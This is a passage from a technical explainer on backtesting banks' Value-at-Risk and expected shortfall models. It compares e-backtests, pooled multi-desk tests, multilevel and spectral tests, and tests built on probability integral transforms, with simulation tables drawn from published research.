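The lower threshold of 3.5 allows too many false rejections for some bets. A bettor who stakes everything on there being no breaches reaches it after 125 days without one, and a correct 99% VaR has a 28% chance of starting with 125 such days. For that bet, only the threshold of 20 keeps false rejections to 5%.

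### How many days does e-backtesting need?

Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated 1,000 sequences of up to 6,000 days of independent losses for each type of error. The table gives the number of days needed for an 80% chance of rejecting a 99% expected shortfall forecast. The Student's t distribution has five degrees of freedom.

| Error in the forecast | Distribution of losses | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 20 |
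|---|---|---|---|
| VaR and expected shortfall 50% too low | Normal | 46 | 84 |
| | Student's t | 100 | 176 |
| VaR and expected shortfall 30% too low | Normal | 147 | 276 |
| | Student's t | 465 | 868 |
| VaR and expected shortfall 10% too low | Normal | 1,708 | 2,861 |
| | Student's t | over 6,000 | over 6,000 |
| VaR correct, gap between VaR and expected shortfall halved | Normal | 3,670 | over 6,000 |
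| | Student's t | 4,406 | over 6,000 |
| Bank assumes normal losses with the correct variance | Student's t | 1,218 | 2,114 |

The method detects large errors within a year or two because they cause many breaches. If losses follow the Student's t distribution and VaR is 30% too low, the breach rate is about 3.3%. The 465 days then contain about 15 breaches, and the chance of a year with no breaches is 0.03%.

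Errors that affect only the losses beyond a correct VaR are much harder to find, because breaches still occur on just 1% of days. The 3,670 days in the table contain about 37 breaches. A year with no breaches provides no evidence about this error, because its probability is 8.1% whether the expected shortfall is right or wrong.

For a 99.9% forecast with a correct VaR, even 6,000 days contain only six breaches on average. In most of the simulated cases, a sample of that size gave the test less than an 80% chance of rejecting the forecast at a threshold of 3.5, even though the bank's gap between VaR and expected shortfall was a tenth or less of the true gap.

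A forecast can also be right on average but wrong at particular times. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated volatility that rose and fell over 500 days while the bank's forecast stayed constant. Over 1,000 days, the standard method reached 3.5 in 36% of simulations. A version that based its stakes on only the last 50 days reached 3.5 in 65%, because it raised its stakes while losses were clustering and reduced them afterwards. This version suits a reviewer who suspects that a VaR model adjusts too slowly.

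The method normally requires forecasts of both VaR and expected shortfall. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes the VaR requirement for banks that report only expected shortfall. Without the VaR forecast, the bettor's money grows more slowly, so errors are harder to detect.

Oestmann and Dickhaus also prove that no record is long enough to guarantee detection for every possible distribution of losses. Suppose the bank with the 11.5 million expected shortfall forecast has overlooked a one in 10,000 daily chance of losing 1 billion. That risk raises its true expected shortfall to about 21 million. The bank still has a 97.5% chance of a year without that loss, and its results for such a year would show no sign of the risk.

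## How much do longer records and pooled portfolios help?

Longer records and pooled portfolios both give a test more breaches, but the amount of information grows more slowly than the number of observations. A long record mixes today's model, portfolio and market with earlier ones. Trading desks that depend on the same market tend to have breaches on the same days.

### What extra years add

The table shows how often Kupiec's test rejects a wrong 99% VaR, using the ranges of acceptable counts that Kupiec published.

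| True breach rate | 255 days | 510 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 44% | 78% |
| 0.5% | practically never | 28% | 44% |
| 0.1% | practically never | 91% | 99.6% |

Earlier years also help a reviewer interpret a year without breaches. Over four years, a correct 99% VaR has a 29% chance of at least one such year. If a bank has ten breaches in 1,000 days and none in the last 250, that is weak evidence that the breach rate has fallen, because ten breaches placed at random would all miss the final year 5.5% of the time. This comparison doesn't use the VaR's stated breach rate, so it works even if the VaR was wrong throughout.

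More data doesn't help a test designed to detect the wrong kind of error. Berkowitz and colleagues simulated a VaR that reacts too slowly. When the record grew from 250 to 1,500 days, the power of the regression test on the first desk rose from 42.0% to 73.7%. The power of the joint Markov test, which checks only for breaches on consecutive days, rose from 18.6% to only 20.2% on that desk and fell from 21.1% to 16.0% on the second.

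### Changes in the model, portfolio and market

David and Zumbach (2022) report in *Multivariate backtests and copulas for risk evaluation* that volatility can be ten times higher in a crisis than in a quiet period, so they divide each return by a volatility forecast before testing. A breach record already contains a similar adjustment, because it compares each loss with that day's VaR. Changes in the market or the portfolio therefore don't invalidate a long record if every forecast was correct for its day.

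A pass over a longer record is hard to interpret if the model changed partway through. Suppose a bank overstated its VaR for three years, with a true breach rate of 0.1%, and then introduced a new model with a rate of 3%. Over the full 1,000 days it should expect about eight breaches, and it would pass Kupiec's test 91% of the time. Testing the last year alone would detect the new model's error in more than 60% of cases. A reviewer who knows when the model changed should therefore test each period separately, although the new model's record, which matters most, is then short again.

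### Reconstructed backtests

A bank can test a new model on past data instead of waiting for new results. For each past date, the bank gives the model only the data available by then, computes a VaR and compares it with the next day's result. David and Zumbach's main example, which pairs the German DAX and American Dow Jones share indices, covers 3,791 days from 2006 to 2021. Over that many days, an accurate 99% VaR would have 38 breaches on average.

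The bank must also choose which portfolio to backtest. Using the positions it held on each date tests the model on the mix of risks the bank took. Using today's positions throughout is more relevant to the current VaR, but the resulting profits and losses are hypothetical. The two profit-and-loss histories can differ greatly. Berkowitz and colleagues noticed that one desk's VaR sometimes shifted while its actual results did not. They suggest this can happen when a desk buys a recently volatile asset, because the reconstructed history of the new portfolio is then volatile even though the desk's own history was calm.

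Hindsight can affect a reconstructed backtest even if no forecast uses future data. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a model on the same 1,000 days and keeps one that passes. If each version has a true breach rate of 2% and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is more than 90%. Real versions are tested on the same history, so their results are not independent and the chance is lower, but choosing a version that passed still favours lucky models. A model designed after 2008 has a similar advantage when the bank tests it on 2008, because its designers knew what had gone wrong.

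David and Zumbach reduce this problem by taking the few parameters of their volatility model from earlier research instead of fitting them to each series. A bank can do something similar by fixing the model before the test, setting aside years of data that the designers never used, and recording how many versions it tried.

### Ten independent desks

Pooling collects more observations from the same period. Suppose a bank has ten trading desks with independent results, each with its own 99% VaR. Over 250 days they provide 2,500 daily forecasts and 25 expected breaches. If all ten models are correct, the chance that no desk has a breach is

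$$0.99^{2500} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-11},$$

or about one in 80 billion. For a single desk it is 8.1%. A joint empty record is therefore overwhelming evidence that at least some of the VaRs are overstated, and the rule of three limits the average breach rate to 0.12%.

Pooling also helps detect smaller errors. If every desk has a true breach rate of 0.5%, an exact one-sided test of 5% size on the total count detects the overstatement 87% of the time. No test of the same size on one desk's breach record over a year can detect it more than 18% of the time.

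### How a shared market factor reduces the sample

Desks at one bank are rarely independent. A simple model divides each desk's loss into a market part $M$, common to all desks, and a part $e_i$ of its own:

$$L_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i.$$

All the parts are independent standard normal variables, so $\rho$ is the correlation between any two desks' losses. Let $P_0$ be the probability that no desk has a breach on a given day. The effective number of desks, $\ln P_0/\ln 0.99$, is the number of independent desks that would have the same probability of a day with no breaches.

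| Correlation between desks | Days with no breach at any of ten desks | Effective number of desks | Chance of a joint empty year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 10 | 1 in 80 billion |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 6.9 | about 1 in 30 million |
| 0.9 | 97.1% | 2.9 | 0.07% |
| 0.99 | 98.5% | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 1 | 8.1% |

At a correlation of 0.5 between desks, a year with no breaches at any desk is still extremely strong evidence. It becomes as weak as a single desk's year without breaches only when the desks are almost identical.

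The effective sample shrinks further when desks tend to have extreme losses together. In simulations of 50 desks with correct risk models and a correlation of 0.5, Balter found no breach at any desk on 82.8% of days, about what 19 independent desks would produce. Adding Student's t dependence, which makes extreme losses coincide more often, raised the share to 90.8%, equivalent to about ten independent desks.

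Dependence weakens a test for too many breaches more severely. With a correlation of 0.5 between losses, the correlation between two desks' breach indicators is only 0.12, but that is enough to double the variance of the ten-desk total. If the bank has 35 breaches instead of the expected 25, the excess is 2.0 standard deviations under independence but only 1.4 after allowing for correlation. Measured by this variance, ten desks provide as much information as 4.8 independent ones, 50 provide as much as 7.2, and no number of desks provides more than 8.3 would.

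Even when desks are fully independent, their records cover the same year. If the market was calm that year, ten records without a breach provide no more evidence about a crisis than one does.

### How pooling hides an understated desk

A pooled count tests the average breach rate. Suppose nine desks have a true rate of 0.5% and the tenth has 5.5%. The average is exactly 1% and the expected total is still the usual 25 breaches, so the pooled test will normally pass. The tenth desk would average about 14 breaches a year and, if tested separately, would fail Kupiec's test almost every time.

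Balter and McNeil (2024) warn in *Multivariate Spectral Backtests of Forecast Distributions under Unknown Dependencies* that adding up the desks' profits and losses before testing can hide the same error. They also warn that the overstated desks are not necessarily harmless, because an overestimate of risk may become an underestimate if a desk switches from owning an asset to betting against it. The desk's losses then come from the opposite end of the distribution.

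The four real desks studied by Berkowitz and colleagues show how much one desk can influence a pooled result. They had nine, five, one and four breaches, a total of 19 in 2,930 daily forecasts. Correct models would average 29. If the desks are independent, the chance that correct models would produce so few breaches is about 3%. Without the desk that had a single breach, the chance is about 17%. The pooled test therefore suggests that the bank's VaRs are too high, but most of the evidence comes from that desk, and the first desk had almost exactly the expected number of breaches.

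Berkowitz and colleagues also used information from all the desks without pooling their breaches, by adding the four desks' VaR forecasts to each desk's regression test. This lowered the second desk's p-value from 13% to 4%, but raised the p-value of the desk with one breach from 3% to 10%. One p-value of 4% among four tests is not strong evidence.

### Multi-desk tests

Testing every desk separately avoids the averaging, but with 50 desks some correct models will fail by chance. To limit these false rejections, the Bonferroni method divides the overall 5% size among the desks, so each test has a size of 0.1%. With 250 days and a normal approximation, Balter calculates that the method rejects if any desk has eight or more breaches. This happens 18.2% of the time for 50 independent desks with correct models. Balter attributes the excess partly to the method ignoring dependence, but the Bonferroni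 bound holds under any dependence. The normal approximation causes the excess, and raising the cut-off to nine breaches reduces the overall size to 5.1%.

Balter's main alternative takes the share of desks with a breach each day, averages it over the record and compares the result with 1%:

$$T = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\bar Z - 0.01}{\sigma_Z}.$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the average share, $n$ is the number of days and $\sigma_Z$ is the standard deviation of the daily share. The best method Balter tried for finding $\sigma_Z$ takes each desk's variance from the null hypothesis and estimates only the correlations between the desks' breach records.

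Balter ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. In the wrong models, the bank assumed that losses were normal when they followed a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance, which gives a true breach rate of about 1.5%. The table shows the test's size, and its power when every desk made this mistake.

| Dependence between desks | 50 desks, 250 days | 100 desks, 250 days | 50 desks, 500 days |
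|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% / 99.9% | 4.4% / 100% | 4.2% / 100% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 4.1% / 65.3% | 4.0% / 67.5% | 4.8% / 87.9% |
| Correlation 0.5, joint extremes | 4.0% / 39.5% | 4.2% / 41.5% | 4.6% / 64.5% |

Each cell gives size, then power. Every power figure is well above the 19.2% that a one-sided test counting one portfolio's breaches achieved against a similar error. Doubling the number of days adds a lot of power, while doubling the number of correlated desks adds almost none, as the ceiling on the effective number of desks implies. Ignoring the correlation would be a serious mistake, since it raises the size to 24.2% with 50 desks and 250 days.

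The power depends on most desks having a faulty model. For a related test that also uses confidence levels around 99%, power fell from 65.7% to 12.8% when only a quarter of 50 correlated desks had one.

Balter also extended a test by the statistician William Cochran so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel. It adds up the squared gap between each desk's breach count $Y_i$ and the expected count:

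$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(Y_i-2.5)^2.$$

In the example with nine overstated desks, the tenth desk's expected excess of 11.25 breaches alone adds 127 to the test statistic, far above the cut-off of about 45 for ten independent desks. With 50 desks, a correlation of 0.5 and 250 days, the test had a size of 4.4%, and its power was 60.2% when all the desks were wrong. With independent desks, its size was 12.0%, so one year is too short for the test's approximation to be accurate when desks are independent.

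A joint record with no breaches is still difficult to test. Balter's averaging test is one-sided and accepts such a record. The extended Cochran test needs the correlations between the desks' breach records, but an analyst can't estimate these from records that have no variation and has to use the correlations between the desks' profits and losses instead.

### The 2026 test for very rare breaches

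Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting*, designed a test for hundreds of portfolios or assets. Like Hoga, they let the predicted breach rate fall as the record gets longer. If the expected count stays at 2.5, the distribution of the actual count remains skewed and concentrated on a few whole numbers however long the record is, so the usual normal approximation fails.

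When an analyst tests each asset separately and looks at the result that is largest in absolute value, the test can reject correct models almost every time. With 100 independent assets, correct 99% VaRs and 500 days of data, the cut-off for that result is about 3.5. An asset with one breach instead of the expected five gets a statistic of −4.0, because the variance estimated from its record is too small. In 98% of samples, at least one asset has one breach or none. An asset with no breaches has no statistic, as in the Wald test.

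Pooling all the assets solves this problem but lets errors cancel. Chen and Zhou therefore pool the assets in many overlapping subsets, compute a standardised average for each and use the largest in absolute value.

Which errors the test can detect depends on how the subsets overlap. Suppose four assets are arranged in a circle and the analyst pools neighbouring pairs. If their errors alternate between too high and too low by the same amount, the errors cancel in every pair and the test can't detect them. With five assets, the errors can't alternate all the way around the circle, so two neighbours must have errors of the same sign, which don't cancel. Chen and Zhou prove that pooling groups of neighbours reveals every pattern of errors when the group size and the number of assets have no common factor greater than 1.

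Overlapping subsets give related results, so no standard table supplies the cut-off. The analyst estimates it by multiplying each day's pooled values by a random number from a normal distribution, recalculating the largest statistic and repeating this many times. All assets get the same multiplier on a given day, which preserves the dependence between them.

In their main breach simulations, Chen and Zhou used 500 days and 100 assets. The true breach rate was 2.5% for 20 assets, 0.5% for 60 and the correct 1% for the other 20, so the average was exactly 1%. Pooling all the assets gave an accurate size but little power, and testing each asset separately failed. The subset test detected the errors. Larger subsets improved its size but let more of the high and low breach rates cancel out.

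They then tested three VaR methods on 92 large American companies over 502 days in 2023 and 2024. Correct forecasts would produce about 462 breaches in total. All three methods passed, with p-values of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.91.

The theory requires dependence between suitably ordered assets to fade quickly with distance, and the simulations link only neighbours or near neighbours. A market factor that affects every asset breaks this condition. Chen and Zhou support the assumption by showing that, after adjusting for volatility, extreme losses in their data mostly coincided within small groups of companies. A bank whose desks all lose money in the same crash could not rely on this assumption. With only ten desks, it would also have too few breaches in each subset, and if it had no breaches, it could not compute the statistic.

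## Do tests at lower confidence levels or on the whole distribution help?

Tests at lower confidence levels can detect an overstated VaR within a year even when there are no breaches at 99%, because losses exceed a lower threshold more often. Their results apply to the 99% VaR only if the model makes a similar error at both levels.

Suppose daily losses follow a normal distribution and a bank overstates its VaR by half at every confidence level. It would average 0.06 breaches of its 99% VaR over 250 trading days, and 94% of such years would have none. An exact test at the 5% significance level can't reject a 99% VaR model for recording no breaches in 250 days. At 95% confidence, the bank would average 1.7 breaches a year, compared with 12.5 for a correct model.

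| VaR level | Breaches promised in 250 days | Breaches expected if VaR is overstated by half | One-sided test rejects at | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 0.06 | no count | 0% | 0% |
| 97.5% | 6.25 | 0.41 | 1 or fewer | 1.3% | 94% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 1.7 | 5 or fewer | 1.3% | 99% |

Smaller errors are harder to detect. If the VaR is 20% too high, the same tests have 32% power at the 97.5% confidence level and 44% at 95%.

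The 95% record also helps to separate luck from overstatement after a year with no 99% breaches. A correct model should still have about ten losses between its 95% and 99% VaRs in such a year. The bank that overstates its VaR by half should have one or two.

Lower confidence levels also avoid most of the problems with computing the tests. In *Backtesting VaR and ES Under the Magnifying Glass*, Argyropoulos and Panopoulou (2019) simulated share returns with changing volatility and calculated VaR from the previous 250 days. More than 40% of one-year records had at most one breach at 99% confidence, compared with almost none at 95%.

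Using clean profit and loss matters more with these tests because they are more sensitive. The earlier bank has a correct 99% VaR of 10 million and earns daily fees of 2 million. Its correct 95% VaR is 7.1 million, but losses after fees exceed that on only 1.7% of days, so the 95% test in the table would reject this correct model in 73% of years.

### Several VaR levels at once

A multilevel test checks how losses are spread across several thresholds. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, start at 97.5% and divide the remaining 2.5% into equal parts. With four levels, the thresholds are the 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% VaRs, all of which the bank must forecast every day.

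These four levels were chosen because the average of their VaRs is close to the 97.5% expected shortfall. A model that gets all four VaRs right should therefore get expected shortfall nearly right too. For normal losses, the average is 2.20 standard deviations and the true expected shortfall is 2.34.

The four thresholds divide losses into five ranges. Let $O_j$ be the number of days in range $j$ and $\theta_j$ the probability that the model assigns to it. Pearson's statistic is

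$$S=\sum_{j=0}^{4}\frac{(O_j-T\theta_j)^2}{T\theta_j}.$$

If the model is correct, an average of 243.75 out of 250 daily losses fall below the 97.5% VaR and 1.56 fall in each of the four ranges above it. The usual test rejects when $S$ exceeds 9.49, the 5% critical value of the chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Nass's version adjusts the statistic and the degrees of freedom to allow for small expected counts.

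A likelihood-ratio test can use the same counts. If it estimates each probability separately, any empty range puts zero times the logarithm of zero in the formula. At least one of the upper ranges is empty in 61% of years. Kratz and colleagues avoid the zero terms by fitting all the probabilities with two parameters, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. A correct model has $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and the critical value is 5.99.

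Pearson's test is poor at detecting an overstated VaR. Suppose no loss in 250 days exceeds even the 97.5% VaR, which has a 0.18% chance of happening if the model is correct. Pearson's statistic is then only 6.41, so the model passes, and it also passes Nass's version. The two-parameter likelihood-ratio test rejects the model on the same record, with a statistic of 12.66. Pearson's test rejects only after 371 such days. The bank in the opening example has no losses above its 97.5% VaR in about two thirds of years, so Pearson's four-level test would usually miss an error that a simple count at 97.5% detects 94% of the time.

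Multilevel tests are better suited to detecting a wrong tail shape. Kratz and colleagues simulated a bank that assumes normal losses when the true distribution is a Student's t with the same variance. The table shows rejection rates for tests with a nominal size of 5%, from 10,000 simulations per setting. The t distribution with three degrees of freedom has the fatter tails.

| Test | 250 days: size | Power, 5 degrees of freedom | Power, 3 degrees | 1,000 days: size | Power, 5 degrees | Power, 3 degrees |
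|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% breach count, one-sided | 4.0% | 17.7% | 13.5% | 3.8% | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Pearson, 4 levels | 5.6% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 5.0% | 40.2% | 55.6% |
| Nass, 4 levels | 5.0% | 12.8% | 12.1% | 4.7% | 39.5% | 54.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, 4 levels | 6.5% | 15.8% | 24.4% | 5.5% | 46.4% | 75.4% |
| Likelihood ratio, 8 levels | 6.5% | 21.6% | 35.4% | 5.8% | 61.8% | 87.7% |
| Likelihood ratio, 64 levels | 6.1% | 33.7% | 51.9% | 5.7% | 80.5% | 96.8% |

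With one year of data, Pearson's and Nass's tests don't improve on counting breaches at the 99% level. The likelihood-ratio test improves more, particularly when it uses many confidence levels.

Counting breaches only at 97.5% would be a bad substitute for these tests. The 97.5% loss is 1.96 standard deviations for the normal distribution and 1.99 and 1.84 for the two t distributions, so the breach rates hardly differ. Even with 2,000 days, a two-sided test of the 97.5% breach count rejected the wrong model only 7.3% of the time for the first t distribution and 16.6% for the second.

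Testing at more confidence levels does little to detect a model that reacts slowly to changes in volatility, a common cause of years with no breaches. In a simulation with 1,000 days of changing volatility, a likelihood-ratio test at the 97.5% level alone rejected historical simulation 36.8% of the time, while the eight-level version rejected it 43.8% of the time. When the bank tracked volatility properly but assumed normal tails, testing at eight levels raised the rejection rate from 8.2% to 71.2%.

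Lower levels can also reveal problems in real data that the 99% count misses. Kratz and colleagues applied a volatility model with Student's t losses to the S&P 500 share index from 2008 to 2011. Over 1,009 days, losses exceeded the 99% VaR 15 times, compared with an expected ten, and a one-sided test gave a p-value of 6%. But losses exceeded the 97.5% VaR 48 times, compared with an expected 25, and the eight-level test clearly rejected the model.

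### Probability integral transforms

The probability integral transform (PIT) of a day's loss is the probability, under the bank's forecast distribution, of a loss no larger than the one that occurred. A PIT of 0.93 means that the bank forecast a 7% chance of a larger loss that day.

If the forecasts are correct, PIT values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A loss exceeds the 99% VaR when its PIT is above 0.99, so one series of PIT values records the breaches at every confidence level.

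For example, if the bank in the first section assumes normally distributed losses with an average of zero, its five-day breach record of (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0.235, 0.928, 0.998, 0.657, 0.988). The near-breach on day 5 is now distinguishable from the gain on day 1.

One test of the whole distribution converts each PIT value $P_t$ into

$$z_t=\Phi^{-1}(P_t),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the model is correct, each $z_t$ is a standard normal variable and $\sum z_t^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $T$ degrees of freedom. In the opening example, the bank's standard deviation is 1.5 times too large, so the variance of $z_t$ is 0.44 instead of 1. A one-sided 5% test then needs only 22 days for 80% power. The exact test of an empty 99% record needs 299 days before it can reject at all.

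The whole-distribution test gains this speed by using data from ordinary days, so it can reject a model for errors unrelated to large losses. A supervisor has little reason to care whether a bank misjudges the difference between a small gain and a small loss.

Since 2013, US banks have had to report a PIT value for each significant part of their trading portfolio every day. The data need checking. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2019) examined ten portfolios over three years and found a few cases in which a bank reported a PIT of 1 for a loss smaller than its VaR.

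### Berkowitz's censored tail test

In 2001 Berkowitz proposed a test that keeps the exact size of large losses but treats all smaller ones alike. The analyst chooses a threshold $\alpha$, such as 95%, and converts it to $c=\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$. Any day with $z_t$ below $c$ counts only as "below the threshold", so it is censored, like an unfinished wait for the first breach. With $T_0$ such days, the log-likelihood is

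$$T_0\ln\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sum_{z_t>c}\left[\ln\phi\!\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\ln\sigma\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The test compares the best-fitting $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with 0 and 1, and rejects at 5% if the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 5.99. It needs a PIT value for each loss above the threshold, but for other days it is enough to know that the loss was below it.

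If no loss exceeds the threshold, the second term disappears and the statistic approaches $-2T\ln\alpha$. Many combinations of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ then fit almost equally well, so software may fail to converge.

| Threshold, with no losses above it in 250 days | Statistic | P-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.03 | 8.1% | pass |
| 97.5% | 12.66 | 0.18% | reject |
| 95% | 25.65 | 0.0003% | reject |

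When no losses exceed the threshold in Berkowitz's test, its p-value equals the probability that a correct model has no such losses, as in Christoffersen's joint test. The test therefore adds no information to a 99% record without breaches if its threshold is also 99%. If the threshold is 95%, the test still uses the number and size of the losses between the two levels.

Kratz and colleagues show that their two-parameter likelihood-ratio test approaches Berkowitz's test as the number of levels grows. Their 64-level results are therefore a good guide to how Berkowitz's test performs with a 97.5% threshold. At 64 levels, their test has a size of 6.1% with one year of data, and power of 33.7% and 51.9% against the two fat-tailed distributions.

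### Spectral tests

Spectral tests let the supervisor decide how much each confidence level matters. Gordy and McNeil give every day the value

$$W_t=\int_0^1 g(u)\,\mathbf{1}\{P_t\ge u\}\,du,$$

where $g(u)$ is the weight on level $u$ and the indicator equals 1 if the loss exceeds the VaR at that level. The test compares the average value, $\bar W$, with its mean $\mu_W$ and standard deviation $\sigma_W$ under a correct model:

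$$Z=\sqrt{T}\,\frac{\bar W-\mu_W}{\sigma_W}.$$

In large samples, a two-sided 5% test rejects if $Z$ is below −1.96 or above 1.96. If all the weight is on the 99% level, $Z$ is the signed score statistic from the coverage test, which equals −1.59 after a year with no breaches.

If the supervisor weights all levels from 95% to 99.5% equally, $W_t$ is zero for a PIT below 0.95, rises steadily to 0.045 at a PIT of 0.995, and stays at 0.045 for higher PITs. If the model is correct, $W_t$ has a mean of 0.00124 and a standard deviation of 0.00624. An otherwise ordinary year with no 99% breaches gives a $Z$ of about −1.1, so the model passes. In the opening example, $Z$ averages about −2.9 and the test rejects the model in about 99% of years. A year with no losses above the 95% VaR gives a $Z$ of −3.1.

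A narrower range from 98.5% to 99.5% is closer to the VaR that supervisors care about, but it contains fewer losses. With no losses above 98.5% in 250 days, $Z$ is only −1.74. If there are still none, the two-sided test cannot reject the model until day 317.

Widening the range of confidence levels can reduce a test's power. Gordy and McNeil simulated 750 days in which the bank assumed normal losses but the true distribution was a Student's t with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. A test with equal weighting had 33.8% power over the narrow range, about the same as a 99% breach count, but only 6.4% over the wide one. The normal model's VaR is slightly too high at 95% and too low at 99%, with the error changing sign at about 97.1%, so the errors largely cancel over the wide range.

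Combining two weightings solves much of this problem. One emphasizes higher levels and the other lower levels, so the test can detect errors in opposite directions. Over the wide range, the test had a size of 5.0% and power of 45.1% against the same distribution. Its power was 85.8% against the t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

One of the ten real portfolios had no 99% breaches in three years. A correct model has about a 0.05% chance of this, and the test on the breach count already rejected the model with a p-value of 0.6%. The PIT values show more clearly that the model overstated risk, since only two losses exceeded the 95% VaR, when a correct model would average 37. Tests using the PIT values rejected the model at the 1% level under every weighting that Gordy and McNeil tried.

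PIT values can also be tested for clustering when there are no breaches. Gordy and McNeil replace past breaches in the regression test with $|2P_{t-1}-1|^4$, which is near 1 after a large gain or loss and near 0 after an ordinary day. With equal weights over the narrow range and the previous four days, this change raised the test's power from 10.8% to 32.6% in simulations of 750 days with clustered volatility but otherwise correct PIT values. The test's size rose from 4.8% to 6.7%.

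For the portfolio without breaches, the new version of the regression test gave a result where the standard one was undefined. Over the narrow range, its p-value was 10.7%, compared with 0.3% for the test without past days. No PIT value reached 0.985, so $W_t$ was zero every day and had no variation for past volatility to explain. The extra terms only raised the critical value. Over the wide range, where $W_t$ varied, the test still rejected.

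### Expected shortfall tests that need breaches

Some tests of expected shortfall use only the days on which losses exceed VaR. McNeil and Frey's exceedance residual test subtracts the forecast expected shortfall from each of these losses, usually divides the result by the forecast volatility, and checks whether the average is zero. The test cannot be computed if there are no breaches at the VaR level it uses.

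The Basel rules use 97.5% expected shortfall, so the test uses breaches of the 97.5% VaR. A correct model that has no breaches of its 99% VaR in a year still averages 3.8 breaches of its 97.5% VaR. But for normal losses, the 97.5% expected shortfall (2.34 standard deviations) is almost equal to the 99% VaR (2.33). If no loss exceeds the 99% VaR, every loss is below the expected shortfall, so every residual is negative and the expected shortfall looks too high even if it is correct.

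Exceedance residual tests also miss some errors in long records. Dimitriadis and Bayer (2019), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, found that these tests could hardly detect a wrong volatility model or forecasts made for the wrong confidence level. The tests check the gap between VaR and expected shortfall, so they can miss a bank's errors if it understates both consistently.

The e-value test of expected shortfall also depends on breaches. Oestmann and Dickhaus found that it needs considerably less data at 95% confidence than at 99%.

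### Expected shortfall tests that work without breaches

Other tests give a result for every record, although ordinary days may contribute only zeros. Du and Escanciano replace the breach indicator with a measure of how far each loss goes into the tail. For 97.5% expected shortfall and a PIT of $P_t$, the daily value is

$$H_t=\frac{\max(P_t-0.975,\,0)}{0.025}.$$

The coverage version of the test is a spectral test that weights every level above 97.5% equally. The quantity it averages has a mean of 0.0125 if the model is correct. In a year with no losses above the 97.5% VaR, the test statistic is −2.19, so a two-sided 5% test rejects the model. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou found only minor size distortions in this test at a 90% confidence level, where the exceedance residual test rejected far too many correct models.

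One of the tests Acerbi and Székely proposed depends on both the number and the size of breaches. It divides each loss above the VaR by 2.5% of the number of days and by the forecast expected shortfall, then adds up the results. The total averages 1 for a correct model and is 0 when there are no breaches. The test needs simulated critical values. A two-sided version would reject a one-year record with no 97.5% breaches, since a correct model produces such a record only 0.18% of the time.

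*Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Moldenhauer and Pitera, 2018) offers a simpler method that needs only profits, losses and expected shortfall forecasts. It adds each day's forecast to that day's result, sorts the totals from worst to best, and finds the largest number of worst totals whose sum is negative. If the worst five totals are −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2 million, the first four add up to −1 million and all five to 1 million, so the count is four.

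If no loss exceeds the forecast expected shortfall, every total is positive and the count is zero. For normal losses and a correct model, this happens in about 8.7% of years, slightly more often than an empty 99% breach record. The test always accepts such a record because it can detect only understated risk.

Dimitriadis and Bayer's regression test uses the forecasts on all days. It models true expected shortfall as

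$$\mathrm{ES}_t=\gamma_1+\gamma_2\,\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_t,$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_t$ is the bank's forecast. A correct forecast has $\gamma_1=0$ and $\gamma_2=1$. If the bank overstates expected shortfall by half, $\gamma_2$ is two thirds.

No loss function can estimate this equation on its own, so the regression also estimates the VaR threshold. The "strict" version of the test uses the bank's expected shortfall forecasts to explain both VaR and expected shortfall, and needs no VaR forecasts. Because the threshold is estimated from the data, the regression can be run even if no loss exceeded the bank's VaR. But a 97.5% threshold leaves only about six days of a year in the tail, and those days provide most of the information about expected shortfall. If the bank's forecast hardly changed during the year, the regression also can't separate $\gamma_1$ from $\gamma_2$.

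The test is less accurate when there are few tail days. In returns simulated from a volatility model fitted to the S&P 500, the strict test, at a nominal size of 5%, rejected 9% of correct forecasts with 250 days of data and 5% with 1,000 days. These figures use standard errors that allow for an inexact threshold equation. With the usual standard errors, the test rejected 24% of correct forecasts at 250 days.

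A simpler version fixes $\gamma_2$ at 1 and tests only $\gamma_1$. It allows a one-sided test for understated risk, which the strict version doesn't. Its two-sided form rejected 14% of correct forecasts with one year of data and 8% with four. After adjusting for differences in how often the tests reject correct forecasts, Dimitriadis and Bayer found that their tests rejected historical simulation forecasts more often than exceedance residual tests did.

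Newer tests have similar difficulties in small samples. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) tests whether an expected shortfall model has omitted useful predictors. In its main power simulations, the test rejected the model 7% to 15.5% of the time when no useful predictor was missing, instead of the intended 5%. The test's power also depended on choosing a test variable related to the omitted predictor.

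### Right at 95%, wrong at 99.9%

The main objection to using lower confidence levels is that a model can have the correct 95% VaR and still be badly wrong about extreme losses. Suppose the bank with a 99% VaR of 10 million assumes that losses are normally distributed, but the true distribution is a Student's t with four degrees of freedom, scaled so that both have the same 95% VaR.

| Confidence level | Bank's normal VaR (millions) | Correct VaR (millions) | True breach rate |
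|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 5.0% |
| 97.5% | 8.4 | 9.2 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10.0 | 12.4 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 13.3 | 23.8 | 0.8% |

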